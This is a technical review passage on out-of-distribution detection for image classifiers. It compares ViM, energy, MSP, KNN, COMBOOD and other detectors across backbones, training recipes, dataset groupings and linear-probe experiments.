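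A residual that is the same, on average, for near-OOD and ID images is enough to explain ViM's losses, because it would add only noise to the energy score. In the model with two normal scores, the energy score's AUROC of 80.91% on CIFAR-100 corresponds to a separation of 1.24 standard deviations, and ViM's 74.98% to 0.95. Noise with a standard deviation 0.83 times that of the energy score would reduce the separation this much. On ImageNet-1K, the ratio would have to be 0.67.

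Zhang and colleagues found that detectors with a higher far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K also tend to have a higher near-OOD AUROC, although near-OOD detection has improved more slowly. ViM departs from this pattern when compared with energy, since its far-OOD AUROC is higher but its near-OOD AUROC is lower.

Averaging over all the datasets can hide this trade-off. Shin and Kim repeated the test with a ResNet-50 and averaged the AUROC over all five OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K, two near and three far. ViM averaged 84.38% and Energy 84.04%, even though ViM was 3.9 points worse on near-OOD data.

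### Seven backbones

Results on ImageNet-1K depend heavily on the backbone. Shin and Kim tested 18 detectors on seven backbones before adding their own score, PLUS. The table shows near-OOD AUROCs for four of these detectors without PLUS.

| Backbone | MSP | Energy | ViM | ViM minus energy | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.52 | 62.41 | 77.03 | +14.62 | 79.99 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.28 | 64.82 | 78.10 | +13.28 | 80.94 |
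| MaxViT-T | 75.92 | 66.09 | 77.84 | +11.75 | 80.12 |
| Swin-T | 76.75 | 73.23 | 75.31 | +2.08 | 78.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.02 | 75.89 | 72.04 | −3.85 | 76.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 72.43 | 70.21 | 66.20 | −4.01 | 71.79 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 78.06 | 78.22 | 73.04 | −5.18 | 77.72 |

ViM beat energy on the four newer architectures, by almost 15 points on ViT-B/16, but lost to it on the three ResNets, including ResNet-50. Testing only one architecture can therefore give a misleading picture of whether adding the residual helps.

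ViM's large gains over energy reflect energy's weak performance as much as the residual's contribution. On ViT-B/16, energy was 11 points worse than MSP, although both use only the logits. ViM beat MSP by 3.5 points on ViT-B/16 and 1.9 on MaxViT-T, but did worse than MSP on the other five networks. Across all seven networks, the average near-OOD AUROC was 75.9% for MSP and 74.2% for ViM.

The energy term may even make ViM worse on some of the newer networks. The plain Mahalanobis distance, which uses only features, beat ViM by 1.5 to 2.0 points on ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-B and MaxViT-T, but was close to chance on the ResNets, with AUROCs between 51% and 57%. A feature-based score can therefore be very good or nearly useless on near-OOD data, depending on the network, and ViM's fixed rule for weighting its residual does not adjust for this.

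The far-OOD results were more consistent, with ViM ahead of energy on six of the seven networks. The exception was ResNet-18, where ViM's far-OOD AUROC was 84.2% and energy's was 88.2%. Most of that gap came from iNaturalist's plant photographs, on which ViM scored 76.7% and energy 89.8%. The ViM paper also reported that iNaturalist was the method's weak point on BiT, and attributed this to small residuals.

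### SSB-hard and NINCO separately

The near-OOD average combines two quite different datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO. On the ResNets, ViM's losses were mostly on SSB-hard.

| Backbone | Energy, SSB-hard | ViM, SSB-hard | Energy, NINCO | ViM, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.80 | 69.39 | 66.02 | 84.66 |
| Swin-T | 68.21 | 68.82 | 78.25 | 81.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.08 | 65.47 | 79.70 | 78.61 |
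| ResNet-18 | 64.82 | 60.00 | 75.60 | 72.40 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 74.69 | 65.46 | 81.76 | 80.63 |

With ResNet-50, ViM's AUROC was 6.6 points below energy's on SSB-hard but only 1.1 points below on NINCO. Known objects appear in about 42% of SSB-hard images, but they could widen the gap only if energy rejected those images more often than ViM did. If both detectors scored them like ordinary ID images, both would have an AUROC of 50% on them, and the gap would shrink.

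A difference in style is another possible reason. SSB-hard images come from the same collection as the known images, while most NINCO images come from elsewhere. If the residual responds partly to style, it should help more on NINCO. This would fit the earlier finding that ViM had no advantage over MSP on unknown classes whose images matched ImageNet-1K in style.

The classes may also matter. SSB's classes were chosen by their distance from the known ones in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, and the hard half contains the closer ones. An unknown class that is very close to a known one may produce no detectable difference in the residual. SSB-hard differs from NINCO in both style and classes, so these AUROCs cannot separate the two explanations.

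### Training recipes

The difference in results between ResNets and newer architectures may come partly from how the networks were trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet-1K that differ only in their training. Its eight OOD datasets fall into four groups: near, far, "extreme" (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and synthetic images.

Some of the recipes mix training images. MixUp blends two photographs and their labels, so a picture might count as 70% dog and 30% car. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and divides the label in proportion to the area. TorchVision 2, a newer recipe from a widely used software library, combines both with further changes.

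| Recipe (ResNet-50) | Accuracy on known classes | Mean AUROC, 21 detectors | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 89.07 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

The FPR95 columns show results on iNaturalist and treat OOD as the positive class, as OpenOOD v1.5 does. Each recipe in the table gives higher classification accuracy than the one above it but worse OOD detection. TorchVision 2 had the highest accuracy of the 56 networks and the second-lowest mean AUROC. Across all 56, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04.

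A likely reason is that mixed labels discourage extreme logits. If the label is 70% dog, training penalizes a network that outputs 99% dog. In the experiments, the highest logits became less spread out, and those of ID and OOD images overlapped more. The original network's features were also 2.9 times as long on average as those of the TorchVision 2 network, and their total variance was 4.2 times as large.

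Detectors that use distances between features, such as KNN and the relative Mahalanobis distance, lost less performance than those that depend on a particular activation pattern. Four ViT-B/16 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K showed the same contrast, so it does not require pretraining on a larger dataset.

This may explain much of ViM's changing lead over energy. Shin and Kim took all seven backbones from TorchVision. TorchVision generally trains its newer architectures with MixUp and CutMix, but the three ResNets use its original weights. If mixing weakens the logits more than the features, energy should get worse and a feature-based residual relatively more useful, as happened on the newer networks. The training recipe and the architecture change together in this comparison, so the architecture may also have an effect.

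*One Model, Many Behaviors* also splits the variance in AUROC by source. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variance, the network for 10% and the detector for 7%. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21%, so how well a detector suited the network mattered more than which detector was better on average. Without the near-OOD group, the interaction's share rose to about a third, because most detectors had similarly low AUROCs on near-OOD data.

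Training can also improve near-OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues combined detectors with AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered versions of the same photograph, so the label stays the same. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 77.49% with MSP and from 78.17% to 82.16% with ASH, the highest in their benchmark. ASH improved without a second score, but the network had to be trained with AugMix, so this gain is not available to a purely post-hoc detector.

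### Pretraining, CLIP and DINOv2

Pretraining on more data usually helps too. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eleven detection methods on many networks and found that the benefit was greatest for methods that use features, but depended strongly on the kind of pretraining. They also found that few detectors consistently beat MSP on NINCO.

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet-1K with two networks that had much broader training, CLIP and DINOv2. All three used the ViT-Base architecture. CLIP learned from images and their captions, and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, so the researchers classified its features with a trained linear classifier that its developers had published.

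CLIP did much better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD data, but had no clear advantage on near-OOD data. DINOv2 did better on both. Both networks may have seen many of the "unknown" classes in pretraining, a problem that also complicates results for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This exposure may help in practice, but it makes the test less informative about how a detector handles new classes.

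The experiment used only MSP and the maximum logit, so it does not show whether a hybrid would add anything. DINOv2's features could make a nearest-neighbour or residual score more useful, but they could also improve the logits so much that a second score would have little left to correct. Zhang and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about CLIP, because most existing detectors do not work with its way of classifying.

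### Regrouping COMBOOD's datasets

A near-OOD gain can appear or disappear depending on which datasets count as near-OOD. COMBOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K follows the first OpenOOD release and includes iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which OpenOOD v1.5 counts as far-OOD. The table regroups the AUROCs that Rajasekaran and colleagues report for a ResNet-50.

| Group | Datasets | KNN | COMBOOD | Gain |
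|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD as published | Species, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O | 80.81 | 81.38 | +0.57 |
| Published near-OOD without v1.5's far-OOD sets | Species, ImageNet-O | 75.88 | 75.90 | +0.02 |
| Far-OOD as in v1.5 | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 89.21 | 90.24 | +1.03 |

COMBOOD's near-OOD gain disappears without the two datasets that v1.5 counts as far-OOD, because its gain on Species and its loss on ImageNet-O cancel out. Under the v1.5 grouping, COMBOOD improves far-OOD detection by about one point.

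The paper has no results on SSB-hard or NINCO, the two datasets in v1.5's near-OOD group for ImageNet. ViM's 2022 experiments, which predate NINCO, did not include them either. Neither paper's ImageNet results can therefore support a claim about near-OOD detection as v1.5 defines it.

Grouping affects absolute AUROC even more than gains. KNN with a ResNet-50 has a near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet of 80.81% in COMBOOD's table and 71.10% in OpenOOD v1.5. Comparing a new detector under one grouping with an old one under the other could therefore show a gain of almost ten points even if the two detectors were identical.

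### Known objects in the test images

A more basic problem with Species is that many of its images contain objects from the 1,000 known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found such objects in 57.0% of the images they sampled from it. Its largest group is fungi, and "mushroom" is a known class. The share was 59.5% in a selection from Places, 53.4% in SSB-easy and 20.2% in ImageNet-O.

By the same calculation as for SSB-hard, a flawless detector would have an AUROC of only about 71.5% on Species. KNN has 76.37% and COMBOOD has 77.71%. If the version they were tested on has a similar share of images with known objects, both must owe part of their results to rejecting those images, and COMBOOD's AUROC on them must be at least 61%. Its 1.3-point gain over KNN could then mean that it rejects known objects such as mushrooms more often, when a user would want it to accept them.

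Known objects can also make a real improvement look smaller. If two detectors treat them as ordinary ID images, a difference of one point on the remaining images shrinks to 0.43 points on Species and 0.58 on SSB-hard. Similarly, when Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects from four datasets and retested a vision transformer, FPR95 (with ID as positive) fell for both MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, but it fell more for the Mahalanobis distance on every dataset. On Species, they report improvements of 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance.

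They add that more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were images that contained a known object. The detector had correctly accepted these images, but the benchmark counted them as failures.

NINCO avoids this problem, so ViM's results there are a fairer guide to its ranking. Among Shin and Kim's 18 detectors, ViM came fifth on NINCO with ViT-B/16, eighth with Swin-T and 13th with ResNet-50. It beat MSP on four of the seven networks, compared with two on SSB-hard, though one of the four wins was by less than 0.1 points. The relative Mahalanobis distance beat ViM on all seven. Clean images therefore improve ViM's standing against MSP, but some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the cleaning, since NINCO also differs from ImageNet in style.

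### The choice of rivals

COMBOOD's tables include ODIN, Gram, KNN and the standard Mahalanobis distance, but leave out most of the simple logit-based scores. This omission matters when CIFAR-100 is the known data, because COMBOOD's near-OOD AUROC was 78.76%, whereas OpenOOD v1.5 gives 81.05% for the maximum logit, 80.91% for energy and 80.27% for MSP, all with a ResNet-18. These three scores are also simpler than COMBOOD and need less compute.

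On CIFAR-10, COMBOOD's near-OOD AUROC of 91.13% is higher than that of all 20 post-hoc detectors in the v1.5 table, the best of which is KNN at 90.64%. Some methods that change how the network learns score higher. LogitNorm, which trains on logits rescaled to a fixed length, reached 92.33%, and RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise rotated images, reached 92.68%. Users who cannot retrain the network cannot use these methods, so the higher scores are not a reason for them to reject COMBOOD.

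Outlier exposure, which trains on images labelled as OOD, reached 94.82% on CIFAR-10 and 88.30% on CIFAR-100. But its training images resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its success on CIFAR-100 to this resemblance. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect classes that nobody anticipated.

A baseline's reported score can also differ between papers that use the same network and datasets. For KNN with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 71.10%, and Shin and Kim report 68.56%. Both used TorchVision's public weights, and their results for MSP agree exactly. A different number of neighbours could explain the 2.5-point gap, which is larger than COMBOOD's near-OOD gain over KNN on any of its four sets of known classes. A fair test of a gain over KNN therefore requires running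 both detectors and tuning them with equal care.

### Training runs

COMBOOD leads KNN by 0.49 points on CIFAR-10, where KNN's result has a standard deviation of 0.20 over three training runs. COMBOOD's table gives a single number without a spread, so how convincing the lead is depends on which networks produced that number.

There are three possibilities:

- COMBOOD's figure is an average over three other networks. With the same standard deviation, the standard error of the difference is 0.20 × √(2/3), or 0.16 points. A gain must then exceed about 0.45 points to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.49 just passes.
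- The figure comes from one other network. The standard error is then 0.20 × √(4/3), or 0.23 points. With only three runs to estimate the spread, a gain must exceed about 1.0 points, and 0.49 fails.
- Both detectors ran on the same three networks. A network that is good for one is probably good for the other, so much of the variation cancels, and 0.49 points could be a reliable gain.

Rajasekaran and colleagues say that they used OpenOOD's trained networks, which makes the third possibility the most likely. Confirming it would require the difference between the two detectors on each network. The gain would be well established for this architecture if the three differences were 0.45, 0.50 and 0.52, but not if they were −0.3, 0.4 and 1.4, even though the average would be about the same.

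Other detectors vary much more between runs. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 1.85 points for ODIN and 2.40 for the standard Mahalanobis distance. The first OpenOOD release reported only one run per method, so a lead of two or three points over its figure for either detector could be due to random variation between training runs.

Studies on ImageNet-1K usually test one set of public weights for each architecture. This saves a great deal of computation, but it can't show whether a gain comes from the detector or from those particular weights. Testing several architectures, as Shin and Kim did, partly makes up for this. ViM did worse than the energy score on all three ResNets, which is harder to dismiss than a loss on one.

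### Single-score detectors

A hybrid's second score is justified only if the hybrid outperforms the best single-score detectors. Shin and Kim's 18 detectors include two clear hybrids, ViM and NNGuide. For each network, the table compares the better of the two with GEN, which uses only the softmax probabilities, and with the best single-score detector. All values are near-OOD AUROCs on ImageNet-1K.

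| Backbone | Better hybrid | GEN | Best single-score detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 77.03 (ViM) | 76.30 | 80.07 (relative Mahalanobis++) |
| ResNet-50 | 77.53 (NNGuide) | 76.85 | 78.17 (ASH) |
| Swin-T | 75.31 (ViM) | 78.97 | 79.70 (relative Mahalanobis++) |
| ResNet-18 | 71.16 (NNGuide) | 70.22 | 73.12 (KL Matching) |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 80.72 (NNGuide) | 79.14 | 79.68 (ASH) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.10 (ViM) | 82.96 | 82.96 (GEN) |
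| MaxViT-T | 77.84 (ViM) | 79.41 | 80.96 (Mahalanobis++) |

The best single-score detector beat the better of the two hybrids on six of the seven networks. This comparison is unfair to the hybrids because there were 16 single-score detectors to choose from. Fixing one detector in advance removes that advantage. Over the seven networks, GEN averaged 77.7% and the relative Mahalanobis distance 77.9%, while the better hybrid for each network averaged 76.8%.

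Unlike GEN, the relative Mahalanobis distance could be counted as a hybrid, since it subtracts one distance from another. If it is one, the table shows that a well-chosen combination can do very well on near-OOD data. But both distances use the same features, so its success does not support the idea that a detector needs two different sources of information.

The performance of a strong single score can depend heavily on the network. ASH was the best of the 18 detectors on ResNet-50, but its near-OOD AUROC was 53.2% on ViT-B/16 and 46.5% on Swin-T. It was also weak on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues measured 75.27%.

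Xu and colleagues introduced SCALE in 2024. It is closely similar to ASH and is one of the 21 detectors in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. Unlike ASH, SCALE keeps every feature value. It multiplies them all by one factor, which depends on how much of their total lies in the largest values. The classifier computes logits from the enlarged feature, and these logits determine the energy score. SCALE therefore changes the input to a single score instead of adding a second one.

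ASH and SCALE both rely on the pattern of activation, which MixUp and CutMix alter. Both detectors also have a percentile to set, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* chooses it from seven values using a validation set that contains OOD images. The study lists no such parameter for ViM, so under this protocol ASH and SCALE get some help from OOD data that ViM does not. A fair test would either tune ViM's residual weight in the same way or fix the percentile in advance.

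## Whether a classifier can tell that a class is new

All the scores in a hybrid usually come from one network, which learned only to separate its known classes. If nothing in that network reflects what makes a new class different, no way of combining the scores can detect it. The objection has three premises:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its known classes.
2. A new class may differ from them in ways that do not help with this task, so the network may not represent the difference.
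3. No function of the features can recover a difference that the features do not contain.

The third premise is a mathematical fact. If the features of new-class images have the same distribution as those of known images, any score computed from those features, including a logit-based one, has the same distribution in both groups, so its AUROC is 50%. Detectors that also use earlier layers, such as COMBOOD, may still exceed 50%.

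### A rabbit in a cat-dog classifier

Suppose a network separates cats from dogs by muzzle length. Its features have two coordinates. The first is high for short muzzles, and the second varies with the lighting. Cats centre on (3, 0) and dogs on (−3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The cat logit is the first coordinate, and the dog logit is its negative. Neither coordinate reflects ear length, because muzzle length was enough to tell the two animals apart.

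A rabbit has a short muzzle, so its feature might be (2.8, 0.3). The table compares it with an ordinary cat at (2.2, −0.8). The nearest-neighbour distance is the expected value for 5,000 stored cats when features are not divided by their length.

| OOD score | Cat | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Energy | −2.21 | −2.80 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.024 | 0.018 |

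The rabbit looks more familiar than the cat on all four scores, so it also does on any sum of them with positive weights. This one example proves little, since every detector misses some images. But if rabbits as a group have the same features as cats, neither a single score nor a trained combiner can separate the two groups.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck), and it reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the dog features overlapped almost entirely with the cat features in a two-dimensional projection, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

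A network can mistake a new class for a known one even when the two look different. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks nearly as confidently as it did real trucks. These networks had only two or three classes, though, and a network with 1,000 classes has to represent many more differences.

### What training removes

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, prove a version of the objection for a linear classifier. Under their assumptions, which include Gaussian classes with equal spread, training with weight decay shrinks the weights to zero in every direction except those in which the means of the known classes differ. A new class that differs from a known class only in the other directions then produces the same outputs as that known class.

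Long and colleagues checked this with four known classes in four dimensions. MSP had an AUROC between 50% and 52% when the new class differed only in directions that training ignores, and between 78% and 80% when it also differed in the other directions. But the proof covers only the classifier's output. In one of the undetectable cases, the new class was 5.7 standard deviations from the nearest known one, so a Mahalanobis distance on the same inputs would have separated them almost perfectly. They left feature-based scores out of this test because the inputs would have served as features. Their theorem therefore resembles the null-space argument, which is a reason to add a feature-based score.

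The objection covers hybrids only if training also removes the difference from the features. Neural collapse gives some support for this. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), it also leaves the means of *C* classes spanning only *C* − 1 dimensions, which is nine for CIFAR-10. But this describes images of the known classes, and the features of a new class can still fall elsewhere. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a proof of a stronger claim, that the features of networks trained on a single domain, such as medical images, lose all information about the domain. It treats partial loss, which is more realistic, separately.

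Networks trained on varied images can retain information that they did not need to predict the labels. Long and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 300 kinds of object in five styles of image, then tested it on the same objects in a sixth style, clip art. MSP barely separated the new style from the old ones (53.0%), but KNN reached 73.7%, so the features contained information about style that the softmax output hardly reflected. This result does not show that the features contain as much information about new classes.

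### Uncertainty and distance are not novelty

Li and colleagues also argue that existing scores measure the wrong thing. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, and feature-based scores measure how far an image is from the training data, but neither measures the probability that the image belongs to a new class.

A classifier can be uncertain about a photograph that shows several objects, even when all of them belong to known classes. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the ID images, logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. A classifier can also be confident about a new class. On the "striped" category of Textures, these scores were close to chance. Averaged over 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

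Distance scores have a different problem, which is that they include many directions in which known and new images do not differ. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the most useful principal components, then computed the Mahalanobis distance from only those components. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet networks. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection with a ViT-S/16 on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing them well requires knowing which OOD images will arrive.

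Li and colleagues tested ViM and a simple sum of the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores, both of which combine features with logits. On Textures, the sum beat both of its parts for some networks. It had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD, and ViM did not consistently beat MSP or the Mahalanobis distance either. On ImageNet-OOD, the Mahalanobis distance with specially chosen components beat ViM on every network shown.

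They conclude that hybrids do not address the underlying problem. This is true where the features overlap completely, but their experiments with hybrids do not show how often that happens. A fixed-weight sum of scores can fail even when the scores contain complementary information. Choosing components improved the results, which shows that the features contained useful information that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance did not exploit.

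### ImageNet-OOD

Because ImageNet-OOD matches ImageNet-1K in style, a detector gains little there by reacting to a new style instead of a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky started from the classes of ImageNet-21K and removed unsuitable ones in several steps:

1. They removed the known classes, along with all broader and narrower categories in WordNet. "Frozen dessert", for example, contains the known class "ice cream".
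2. They removed all organisms, because WordNet's categories for them are inconsistent. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet does not link the two.
3. They removed classes too close to the known ones in the hierarchy.
4. They spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

The table gives average AUROCs (%) over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Max-Cosine uses the angle between the feature and each class's weights.

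| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 |

The largest gain over MSP was 5.5 points on OpenImage-O and 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked at the images on which ViM and MSP disagreed most and found that ViM tended to reject those that resembled textures. Such images seemed to be more common in OpenImage-O.

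Even the small gain of the maximum logit came from separating new classes from misclassified known images, where its AUROC was 61.8% compared with 54.7% for MSP, rather than from recognising new classes better. Its AUROC against correctly classified known images was slightly below that of MSP (86.3% and 86.9%). The gain still counts as progress in new-class detection, since a misclassified image of a known class is not a new class, but it makes the score worse at catching the classifier's mistakes.

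ImageNet-OOD is only a partial test of near-OOD detection. It contains no organisms, so it lacks new dog breeds and birds, which are among the classes most similar to those in ImageNet-1K. The results also provide little evidence about vision transformers, because all 13 networks tested were convolutional.

### How labels limit detection

MSP's AUROC of 79.8% in the same results is evidence against the objection. It is far above chance, so the networks do respond to differences they never had to learn. However, this average could include classes on which the detector fails completely. A detector that separated 60% of the new classes perfectly and was at chance on the other 40% would also have an AUROC of 80%.

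Long and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on different tasks and showed how much the detection of new classes depends on the training labels. The first two networks in the table had the same training images and differed only in their labels. Values are AUROCs in percent.

| What the network learned to tell apart | New classes | MSP | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kinds of object | 50 other kinds of object | 75.1 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
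| 5 styles of image | the same 50 kinds | 51.4 | 51.7 | 51.3 |
| 100 dog breeds | 26 other breeds | 74.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| "Dog" and 99 other classes | the same 26 breeds | 51.4 | 52.2 | 50.3 |

All three detectors performed close to chance when the labels did not require the relevant distinction. This strongly supports the first two premises, at least for the information these detectors can use.

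For the dogs, though, chance performance is arguably correct. If the known class is "dog", a new breed belongs to it, and a good classifier should accept it. Because the network is insensitive to breed, it can recognise an unfamiliar breed as a dog but can't flag it as new. Long and colleagues therefore advise against counting new breeds as OOD for a network that never learned breeds.

### Missing or unused information

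A detector that performs at chance may be missing information that the features contain. A supervised probe can check this by training a simple classifier on the frozen network's features to separate images from known classes from images from new ones, then testing it on other images. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) uses the error of the best linear probe as its theoretical measure of how separable the two groups are.

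Long and colleagues trained linear probes on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, using half of each OOD dataset and an equal number of known images. The table compares the probes' AUROCs with those of the best of ten post-hoc detectors. The last two datasets contain only known classes, in changed styles or corrupted images.

| Test images | Best detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 77.2 | 96.8 |
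| NINCO | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| OpenImage-O | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet-R (restyled) | 88.5 | 96.4 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 86.2 | 98.7 |

On SSB-hard, the best detector scored 22.8 points below perfect, and the probe scored 19.6 points higher than that detector. Taken at face value, these results mean that the features contain most of the information about these classes, but the detectors fail to use it.

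A probe can succeed without detecting that a class is new, so that reading is too optimistic. The probe separated ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C from ordinary images almost perfectly, although neither contains a new class. On SSB-hard, about 42% of the images contain a known object. If that share holds here, the probe's AUROC on those images must be at least 92%, so it cannot have relied on the absence of known objects. It may instead have learned the particular classes in SSB-hard, since the paper describes a split of the dataset by size and does not mention keeping the classes in the two halves separate. A detector could not do this, because it has no examples of the new classes to learn from.

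Li and colleagues ran a similar linear probe and called its remaining error irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% with the largest DINOv2 network. But a linear probe can miss a difference that a more flexible one would find, so its error is only an upper limit on how much information is missing.

A better experiment would use new classes from the same source as the known ones, without any known objects in the images. It would divide these classes into two groups, train probes on one group and test them on both:

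| New images of the training classes | Images of the withheld classes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| near chance | near chance | the features lack the information |
| well above chance | near chance | the information is present, but using it requires examples of the class |
| well above chance | well above chance | the features contain a general sign of novelty |

The probes should include non-linear ones, because otherwise a failure could just mean that the probes were too simple. Running them on a network with broader training would also help. If they succeed there and fail on the original network, the images contain the difference, and the original network lost it.

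PLUS improved near-OOD detection using only ID images and the existing features, which is evidence that some usable information in those features goes unused. There are also signs that the features lack some information. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares training only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 classifier with training the whole network, using examples of outliers in both cases. Its own method reached an FPR95 of 43.4% with last-layer training and 29.7% with whole-network training. The frozen features may have lacked the information that made the difference, or contained it in a form that a linear layer could not use.
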